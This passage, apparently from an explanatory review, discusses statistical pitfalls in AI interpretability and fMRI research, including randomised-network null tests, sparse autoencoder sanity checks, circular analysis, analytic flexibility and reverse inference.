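Researchers still use control tasks and now sometimes design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state came. The researchers trained one set of control probes on labels that depended only on position. For another set, they shuffled the real labels among states at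 the same position, so position could not help a probe tell success from failure among those states.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so the probes had detected more than position.

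### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three random versions: one with all the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, one with everything except the embeddings replaced in this way, and one taken from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of a word's embedding each time the word appeared.

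They then scored how well a language model could explain 100 features from each SAE, since researchers usually use one instead of reading features by hand. The model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. In a second step, a model read passages with certain words marked and judged from the description whether those words had activated the feature.

On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more on the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower.

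The text itself probably supplies much of the structure. Any given word is absent from most passages, so a passage is a sparse combination of many possible items. We can write an embedding as x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D holds a direction for each item. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives WDz. This changes the directions but not z, and an SAE may be able to recover z. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

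On this reading, the SAE finds a real pattern, but the pattern comes from the network's input. The features fit this account. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average explanation score did not reflect this difference.

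Other measures do separate trained from random networks. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks, found that SAEs from a trained Pythia model did significantly better than those from a random one on most measures that use labelled examples. Part of that gap comes from the models themselves, since ordinary probes reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how features relate to one another and found little similarity between SAEs from trained and random models. So the null test counts against one popular kind of score, but, as Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing that a network has learned.

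Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature. They froze one or the other at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

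The soft-frozen version scored nearly as well as a fully trained SAE, with 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstructing the activations and 0.88 against 0.90 for explanation scores. It matched or beat the trained SAE on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken in Paris.

Soft-frozen directions are not very random, though, because they still have room to learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a component of 0.6 along another direction at right angles to that start. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With strictly frozen parts, reconstruction dropped to about 0.6, and fact editing to between 0.57 and 0.63, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. The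 strict baselines are more informative, and trained SAEs beat them on these measures.

The trained SAEs did not clearly beat the baselines when the task was to find the single feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues note that with so many, some will match a concept by chance. Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem with their 50,000 voxels.

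The study also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 combined in each data point. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variance, yet one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, the three designs recovered 7–9% and the fourth 43%. A null test can't detect missed features, because its data contain no true features.

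### A general null test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that works for any method that yields a score:

1. Choose the score, for example a probe's accuracy on new examples or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output.
2. Run the complete method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Make B randomised networks.
4. Run the complete method again on each of them and record the scores.
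5. Compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network, and 3 of 100 randomised networks give 80% or more. Counting the trained network itself, 4 of 101 networks reach that score. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming fourth or better would be p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

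Researchers who test every layer separately also need to correct for multiple comparisons. For a model with twelve layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so reaching the threshold takes at least 239 networks. Researchers can use fewer if they record only the best layer's score from each randomised network and compare the trained network's best score with those, as permutation tests in brain imaging do with the largest cluster from each shuffle.

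Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks in each.

For the first, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDb, using 1,000 sentences and the averaged activations from each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model. At no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

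The second task was to read parts of speech from BERT, using 500 sentences. All layers did much better than a baseline that always guessed the most common tag. Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

For the third, they tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m as it processed their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than that. By the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which is overwhelming statistical evidence for a modest improvement. The model does learn something about geography in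 its layers, but much of the information the probe uses is already in the embeddings.

### Which null answers which question

The result depends on what the researcher randomises. Méloux and colleagues list several options and recommend that papers report which one they used.

| Null | What it destroys | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | Architecture and input text | Did training matter at all? |
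| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | What the embeddings learned | Do the layers add anything? |
| One random block of layers | What that block learned | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Random rotation of the activations | The link to particular neurons or directions | All distances and angles | Are these particular neurons or directions special? |
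| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The network and its activations | Is the score better than chance? |

A mismatch between the null and the claim can make the test worthless. A linear probe scores just as well on rotated activations, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match, so every linear probe would fail a test that used rotation as the null. Rotation is a sensible null for a claim that one particular neuron detects cars, however, since it mixes that neuron with all the others. The film-review probes would easily have passed a test with shuffled labels, as they were far better than guessing. Only the test with random weights showed that their accuracy might not come from BERT's training.

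The choice of random weights can also matter. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones resembled the trained models more than models with the real starting weights did. This difference was clearest in how strongly the features activated in the larger models.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A circuit needs a different comparison, because the claim is that a small part of a trained network does the work. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three properties of an ideal circuit and a test for each:

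- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence.** When researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how little a useless connection matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then cut them.

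They tested six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, which were built into a model by hand, passed all three tests. The other four came from trained language models. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the tests for independence and minimality. A circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed only the minimality test. The last two, which identify the indirect object of a sentence and complete phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, passed none. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the four circuits from trained models made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

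These tests start by assuming the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it. They are strict when there is plenty of data, because even a trivial imperfection will eventually show up. With only a few examples, a poor circuit could pass because the test had too little power to detect its flaws. This is the reverse of the usual situation, where a small sample makes a claim harder to support.

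Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. The researcher chooses how to draw the random circuits, which can make the test easy or hard to pass. Overall, Shi and colleagues concluded that the four circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from being random parts of the network.

### What a pass or a failure means

Anyone who claims that a network learned something needs a result that beats a suitable randomised network. Otherwise the architecture and the input could account for it. But beating a randomised network is not enough. In the toy network with two interchangeable units, an incomplete explanation would pass this test easily. A sentiment probe might beat every random network because the model learned to recognise sarcasm or star ratings, which often go along with sentiment. The test would correctly show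 that training mattered, but not that the probe had found sentiment.

A failed test doesn't show that the information is absent. Most layers of BERT failed to beat random networks on parts of speech, but Méloux and colleagues stress that those layers do contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is in the embeddings from the start and survives a pass through random layers.

The network may even have learned something that the score doesn't reflect. On ELMo's second layer, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, barely above the 96.3% for untrained layers, and a more flexible probe did slightly worse than on the untrained ones. But on the control task, the linear probe scored about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained ones, which means that individual words were harder to identify after training. The probe on the trained layer therefore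 matched the accuracy on untrained layers with less help from memorised words, so it must have relied on something that ELMo had learned. An earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, which Hewitt and Liang discuss, found that probes did clearly better on trained networks than on untrained ones when they had fewer examples from which to memorise words.

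## Results that depend on the analyst's choices

Researchers' choices during an analysis can produce a misleading result even if every test keeps to its stated error rate. In circular analysis, researchers select data using a criterion based on a claim, then use the same data to support that claim. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among many defensible ways of analysing the same data.

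Circular analysis is an error within a single analysis, and it distorts the result even if the researcher planned every step in advance and tried nothing else. Analytic flexibility can mislead even when each analysis is sound, because a researcher may try several and report the one that worked, or readers may assume that any competent analyst would have got the same answer. Measuring the effect in fresh data removes the circularity but not the flexibility, because two teams can analyse the same new scans differently and disagree.

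### Measuring voxels with the scans that selected them

Suppose 16 people fill in an anxiety questionnaire and then have a brain scan, and that all 10,000 voxels contain only noise. For each voxel, a researcher computes the correlation between the 16 signals and the 16 anxiety scores. With so few people, the correlation will exceed 0.62 by chance in about one voxel out of 200, or about 50 in total.

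The researcher keeps those 50 voxels and reports their average correlation, which is about 0.68. It must be higher than 0.62, because the researcher has thrown out every voxel below that. If the researcher instead averages the signals of the 50 voxels before computing one correlation, the result is about 0.99, because averaging cancels most of the noise unrelated to anxiety and keeps the part that happened to correlate with it. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan share noise, so less of it would cancel. A plot shows 16 dots close to a straight line. In a new set of scans, the same 50 voxels would have an average correlation of about zero.

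In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) compared the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 securities over ten trading days. They kept only the securities with the strongest correlations, and those correlations averaged −0.87.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it more likely that the selected voxels have some real correlation, but it also makes the reported correlations more exaggerated. With 16 people and 10,000 voxels, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.89 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. A voxel with a true correlation of 0.5 will usually fail, and if it passes, the researcher will report a correlation of 0.89 or more.

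### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

Vul and colleagues became suspicious because many published correlations between brain activity and personality seemed too high to be possible. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

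Measurement error limits how high such a correlation should be. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between its results on two occasions, and

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Vul and colleagues judged from earlier studies that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and voxel measurements rarely above 0.7. With those reliabilities, the expected measured correlation would be √0.56, or about 0.75, even if brain activity and personality were perfectly related. They used 0.74 as the ceiling. A single study can exceed it by chance, but a literature should not do so regularly.

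"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" covered 55 papers with 274 significant correlations and surveyed the researchers about how they had computed them. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had used a circular analysis: they selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. By the final count, 78 correlations exceeded the ceiling set by the reliability of the measures, and 66 of them came from circular analyses.

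Circular analysis can also create an apparent difference between groups. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues examined, activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and in a second region at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so only the two high values were inflated. The same procedure could have produced this apparent sex difference from random numbers.

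The paper had circulated online under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and some of the researchers it criticised replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that the original studies had made only one inference, a valid test across the whole brain for regions where the correlation is not zero, and that the reported values described the voxels that passed. They simulated studies of typical size and found that noise alone rarely produced large correlations. They also disputed the assumptions behind the ceiling, and estimated from the survey's own data that the bias was only about 0.12.

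In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that all the commentators, including the defenders, accepted that the circular correlations were inflated. They also gave examples of researchers who had treated the values as real measures of how strong the correlations were. One paper, co-written by Lieberman, had claimed that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, compared with 16% for a questionnaire.

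The surveyed studies had 18 participants on average, but those that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16. Vul and colleagues rejected the estimate of 0.12 because inflation varies unpredictably between studies, and they knew of only one reanalysis that had measured it. In that reanalysis, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when the researchers measured it in separate data, so the share of variation explained fell from about 66% to 31%.

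The critics, Vul and colleagues, had also made mistakes. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager counted 54 correlations missing from the version of the paper that circulated online. Vul and colleagues made the proposed corrections except for 35 correlations from a single study, whose relevance they disputed. They also acknowledged that their simulations with pure noise may have led people to think they were dismissing the whole literature as noise. They did not object to a properly adjusted search for correlations that differ from zero.

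The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different claims. If a region's real correlation with distress were 0.4 but the published figure was 0.88, the defenders would be right that the region is involved, and the critics would be right that the figure is badly wrong. The size of the correlation mattered a great deal because researchers in the field were advertising how much of human personality they could explain.

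Another commentator, Yarkoni, blamed small samples more than circularity. Vul and colleagues checked this in their survey and found that smaller studies did report larger correlations, and that the pattern was almost as strong among non-circular analyses as among circular ones. One would expect this if researchers mostly publish significant results, because a correlation has to be large to be significant in a small sample. Avoiding circular analysis therefore removes only some of the exaggeration.

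### How common circular analysis was

The problem extended beyond studies of personality. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. Some of the claims may not have depended on the distorted result, and in other papers the distortion may have been slight.

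"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience" demonstrates a severe case with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels that differed between any two conditions, using all the scans, including those they later used for testing. They then trained a simple classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half, which looks like a test on fresh data. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy.

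The classifier did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers, because the test half had already helped to select the voxels. The chosen voxels were those where chance patterns agreed across both halves. When the researchers selected voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. On the real scans, accuracy in identifying the task also fell to chance, so the circular analysis had produced that effect. Accuracy in identifying the type of object fell only to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

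The distortion can be milder when the region is truly active. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by looking for voxels with a stronger signal in A than in D, properly correcting for multiple comparisons, and then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. It appeared to do so in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would have given that result in about five. Voxels at the edge of the region were selected partly because their noise was high during A.

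The usual remedy is to select voxels with one part of the data and measure the effect with another. Vul and colleagues originally recommended selecting with some of each person's scanning runs and measuring with the rest, but in their reply they accepted that this may be too lenient. Testing on new people guards against both measurement noise and chance in who was recruited. Splitting each person's runs guards only against the noise, because the same people appear in both parts of the data.

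In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) uses "circular" more broadly, to describe studies of brain networks that present something already known as a new discovery because they never test the new idea against a model that includes the established facts. He estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Splitting the data would not fix it, since the established facts hold in both halves.

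### One neuron with several meanings

Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they pick components by their scores. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 features, as many as the one Korznikov and colleagues tested, and a researcher compares them with 40 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Even if coin flips decided which features were active on which reviews, we would expect one or two features to match at least 33 of the 40 labels. A researcher who reported the best feature's accuracy on those reviews would claim to have found a sentiment feature that is right more than 80% of the time, but it would be right about half the time on 40 new reviews.

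A less obvious case is the habit of describing a neuron or feature from its top-activating examples, the ten or so passages in a text collection on which it is most active. The pattern these passages share may be real, but the description is supposed to hold for all inputs, and the only evidence for it is the few passages it was based on.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the collection of text used to study it. They began with 164,246 questions from Quora, where neuron 221 in BERT's last layer was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as one about Johnny Cash. In Wikipedia text, the same neuron was most active on sentences about historical events that began with a date. In sentences from novels, the top examples included a character taking a business card from a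 pocket and another pulling out a walkie-talkie. An analyst who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a clear name.

The researchers then tested how general this was. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections of text.

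They ran the same test on random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of top examples. Arbitrary mixtures therefore looked as meaningful as neurons, so finding an easily named pattern in a neuron's top examples is little evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activations. Sentences from each collection cluster together, and similar sentences lie close to each other within a cluster. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one collection therefore tend to share a theme, but that theme can differ between collections, and the direction need not represent any of them.

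The annotators' imagination also contributed to the illusion, since some found about one pattern for every two sets they read, while one found 1.6 per set. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed unusual sentences, which had seemed like another possible cause because the most distant 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of the top examples.

### Testing a description on other inputs

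If a neuron tracks a concept, the concept should become more common as activation rises over the whole range, in text from different sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by sorting sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated the neuron, then checking whether the count of a given word rose or fell steadily across all five. Five different counts can come in 120 orders, and only two of those rise or fall all the way through, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

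Within a single collection, 23–30% of the neuron-word combinations had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four collections. If the collections were independent, luck would produce a steady trend in all four for only about one combination in 13 million. BERT therefore does seem to have some directions with a consistent meaning, though most trends in one collection don't carry over to the others. The words with the most consistent trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", so these directions may track something as simple as the type or length of a sentence.

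To test any description of a neuron, a researcher can write it from one set of passages, then collect new passages from several sources, with an equal number from each part of the activation range. Someone who has only the description tries to predict how active the neuron will be on each new passage. If the description fits only the extreme top of the range, the predictions for the middle will be no better than guesses.

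The test should also start from examples of the concept and check whether they activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron's top ten examples all mention songs. In a new collection, 60 sentences mention songs. The neuron is strongly active on 300 sentences, of which 30 mention songs. It therefore misses half of the sentences that mention songs, and 90% of the sentences that strongly activate it don't mention them. Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many cases of a concept activate an SAE feature, because some may not.

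Later researchers have followed this advice in part. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that help to predict one particular next word, discusses the BERT illusion and gives two reasons it may not apply. Such neurons probably behave more consistently than those in BERT, and the top examples for each came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. The study therefore covered different sources, but it left activation below the top range for future work.

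### Thousands of defensible fMRI analyses

Researchers using fMRI make so many choices that two studies rarely use the same methods. Carp surveyed 241 published studies and counted 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) then measured how much such choices affect the results by analysing one experiment with every combination of a limited set of options.

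The scans came from 13 people who pressed a button on most trials and had to stop themselves on others. Carp listed ten analysis steps with two to four common options each, such as three amounts of blurring and four ways of allowing for head movement. These options combine into 6,912 complete analyses. He applied five kinds of correction for multiple comparisons to each, which produced 34,560 maps of the difference in brain activity between stopping and pressing.

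The share of the brain's voxels that were significant ranged from 0% to 26.3% across the maps. About 90% of voxels were significant in at least some maps, but none were significant in all of them. Carp concluded that a persistent researcher could find activity almost anywhere in the brain, and that a researcher who hoped to find no activity in a given region could also get that result.

The share of the brain marked as active depended heavily on the kind of adjustment. The median was 12.8% with cluster inference at a threshold of 0.01, but 0.16% with a single-voxel adjustment based on random field theory, even though both are meant to limit false positives to 5%. Some of this gap is legitimate because cluster inference is better at detecting broad, weak activity, but some probably reflects the faulty noise model that Eklund and colleagues exposed four years later.

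Some results appeared in most of the maps. The most consistent voxel was significant in 93% of them, and a voxel in the right inferior frontal gyrus, the region that the original study had linked to stopping, was significant in 77%. Carp thought his results largely supported the original conclusion. He also stressed that flexibility raises the number of false positives only if researchers report selectively. There was direct evidence of selective reporting in clinical trials, but he knew of none in fMRI research. His count does not account for how often researchers use each combination, so the extreme maps may come from analyses that hardly anyone would run.

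### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. The teams were asked to analyse the data as they usually would and answer yes or no for each hypothesis.

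No two teams used the same analysis. On one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant effect, while on each of three others only 5.7% did. On the remaining five, the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. At least four teams reported a significant effect on every hypothesis, so a reader who saw only one of those papers would have had no reason to doubt the result.

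The teams also submitted their maps from before and after applying a threshold. After thresholding, the active areas in two teams' maps typically had almost no overlap. The maps were more alike before thresholding, with an average correlation between teams of 0.18 to 0.52 depending on the hypothesis, and 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps.

The teams' answers still varied about as much when the researchers applied one threshold and one set of regions to every map, so differences in those two choices explain little of the disagreement. Requiring a yes or no answer can turn a small difference into a contradiction. If the threshold is 3.1, a team whose map peaks at 3.2 in the region answers yes and a team whose map peaks at 3.0 answers no.

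A few of the disagreements came from mistakes. On two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were roughly the reverse of most other teams' maps. Four of the seven had used models that failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the activity of doing the task itself. Among the ordinary choices, the smoothness of the final map had the clearest influence, and teams with smoother maps were more likely to report that a hypothesis was supported. The choice of software also seemed to matter, but this effect did not appear in every check.

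Nobody knows the right answers to the nine hypotheses, so the study measured how much the teams disagreed, not how often they were wrong. But when the researchers combined all the teams' maps, they found support for four hypotheses, and most teams had answered no on three of those. Many teams may therefore have missed weak but real effects, whereas Carp worried about false positives.

Researchers did not foresee the result. In a betting market with real money, people who had not analysed the data expected an average of 69% of teams to answer yes, and members of the teams expected 60%. The actual share came near either figure for only one of the nine hypotheses.

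Which choices cause such differences is still an open question, according to Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*. To help answer it, they released the results of 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people. Others have worked on ways to combine the results of many analyses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* applies one such method to maps from 55 of the 70 teams, and assumes that every analysis is correct. The seven reversed maps showed that this assumption needs checking whenever the analyses come from real teams.

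### Circuits that change with the settings

Researchers who look for circuits have similar freedom. They score how much each component of the network matters, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the components that meet some rule, such as having one of the 20 highest scores. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the resulting circuit therefore depends on the whole procedure as well as the model, and researchers seldom report how uncertain it is.

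The analyst chooses the metric, and Lan and colleagues warn that switching between probabilities and logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, can reverse the ranking of components. For example, suppose a model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John", and gives each possible word a positive weight. The probability of a word is its share of the total weight. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the weight of "Mary" to the weight of "John".

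| | Weight of "Mary" | Weight of "John" | All other words | Probability of "Mary" | Ratio of "Mary" to "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head restored | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 1 |
| Head A restored | 2 | 2 | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| Head B restored | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 14% | 1.5 |

Head A matters more than head B if a researcher measures probability, but it contributes nothing to the logit difference, which comes entirely from head B. Each metric captures a real effect, since head A makes the model favour names in general and head B makes it favour Mary in particular. A researcher who reports only one metric will therefore leave out a head that the other would have included.

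Analysts also choose what to substitute for a component's activation when they remove the component. Suppose a component adds 5 points to the right answer's score on one prompt and 4 on an average prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 5 points, so the component looks vital. Replacing it with its average output lowers the score by only 1 point, because most of what the component does is the same for every prompt.

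Researchers who copy activations between two prompts must also choose the second prompt. Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Nanda as showing that this choice can change the result. If the first prompt asks where the Colosseum is, a second prompt asking where the Eiffel Tower is will pick out components that carry information about which landmark is named. A second prompt of scrambled text will probably also pick out components that recognise a question about a place.

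The sample of prompts also affects which components are selected. Suppose two components have true average scores of 0.30 and 0.28, scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the circuit has room for only one of the two. With 50 prompts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.04, and the weaker component will score higher about 31% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.004, and this will almost never happen. Researchers can measure this instability by repeating the search on resampled prompts, and can reduce it by using more prompts. They also need to score the finished circuit on prompts not used in the search, or they will repeat the circular analysis of the brain studies.

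### Two circuits that both pass

More prompts don't help if the network contains two complete ways of producing the same answer, like the toy network in which unit A and unit B each explained the output perfectly. Those two units did the same thing, but two pathways can also work by different methods. For example, suppose a network takes two whole numbers and outputs whether their sum is even. One pathway adds the numbers and checks whether the total is even. The other checks whether both numbers are odd or both are even, without adding them. The network outputs "even" if either pathway does.

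Suppose a network has two pathways for answering questions about pairs of numbers, and only the first computes their sum. One researcher keeps the first pathway and removes everything else. The network still answers every question correctly, and removing any further part breaks it, so the circuit is both sufficient and minimal. The researcher concludes that the network works by addition. A colleague who keeps the second pathway instead finds that it passes the same tests, and concludes that the network never computes the sum. More prompts would not distinguish the two circuits, because the pathways agree on every pair of numbers. Which circuit a researcher publishes may depend only on the order in which their software tried to remove components.

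Switching off one pathway in the intact network is also misleading, because the other pathway takes over and the answers stay the same. Each pathway therefore looks useless when only that pathway is switched off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and names it as the main reason causal methods yield several incompatible explanations. Switching off both pathways together reveals the redundancy, as does forcing one pathway at a time, which resolved the question for units A and B.

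Probes and saliency maps more often suffer from underspecification, where the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations. Restricting the allowed explanations, for instance by using a simpler probe, helps in that case. It would not help to choose between the two pathways, because both exist.

### The dispute over group operations

The two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues describe are a real case of this kind. They concerned small networks that learn group operations, which combine two members of a set into a third by fixed rules. For example, five cards can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as some single reordering. Researchers give the network two reorderings and train it to output the one that results.

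Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks turn each member of the group into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks sort the members into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move the first card to third place. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in a single framework.

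The card example shows how this is possible. A reordering of five cards can be written as a five-by-five table, with a 1 in row 3 of column 1 if the reordering moves the first card to third place and a 0 if it doesn't. The other cells follow the same rule. Multiplying two of these tables gives the table for the combined reordering, so each table is a matrix of the kind in the first account. Each cell also records whether the reordering belongs to one particular coset, as in the second account. A researcher will therefore find matrices by analysing whole tables and cosets by analysing single cells.

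The two teams had also used different methods, so this case involves both the variation in analysis choices seen among the 70 fMRI teams and the ambiguity seen with the two pathways. If either team had trained more networks and repeated its own analysis, it would probably have confirmed its own account each time.

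## Conclusions that the measurement does not support

A researcher can measure something correctly but report it as evidence for a claim it does not support. For example, a researcher might find that a brain region was active and conclude that the participant felt disgust, or find that a probe can read verb tense from a network and conclude that the network relies on tense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as the last of four types of failure.

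More data won't reveal the error, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. A null test may not reveal it either. The brain region would show no activity in a dead fish, but the participant may still have felt no disgust. Similarly, the probe might be more accurate on the trained network than on every randomised one, but the trained network may still not use tense.

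### From an active region to a mental process

In an ordinary fMRI study, researchers give people a task that involves a mental process and look for the brain regions that respond. In reverse inference, they see that a region is active and infer the mental process. Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* described an "epidemic" of such reasoning, including in his own papers. In one study he cites, researchers saw activity in the dorsal striatum when people punished a cheating partner, and concluded that punishing is rewarding.

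Language tasks may activate Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, but it doesn't follow that activity there means language, because other tasks may activate it too. The activity can still be evidence. If L means that a task involved language and A means that the region was active, Bayes' rule gives

P(L | A) = P(A | L) · P(L) / [P(A | L) · P(L) + P(A | not L) · P(not L)].

Poldrack estimated these probabilities from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions. He counted how many reported activity inside a 20 mm cube in Broca's area:

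| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166/869 = 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199/2,353 = 8.5% of the others. If someone gives language a 50% probability before seeing the scan, the activity raises it to

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

The activity raises the odds that the process is involved by a factor of about 2.3, and statisticians conventionally call anything below 3 weak evidence. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task wasn't designed to involve the process, so the starting probability is often lower. The same activity raises a starting probability of 20% to only 36%.

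The factor was better for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. Atlases often draw Broca's area with about the volume of a 28 mm cube.

### When reverse inference is legitimate

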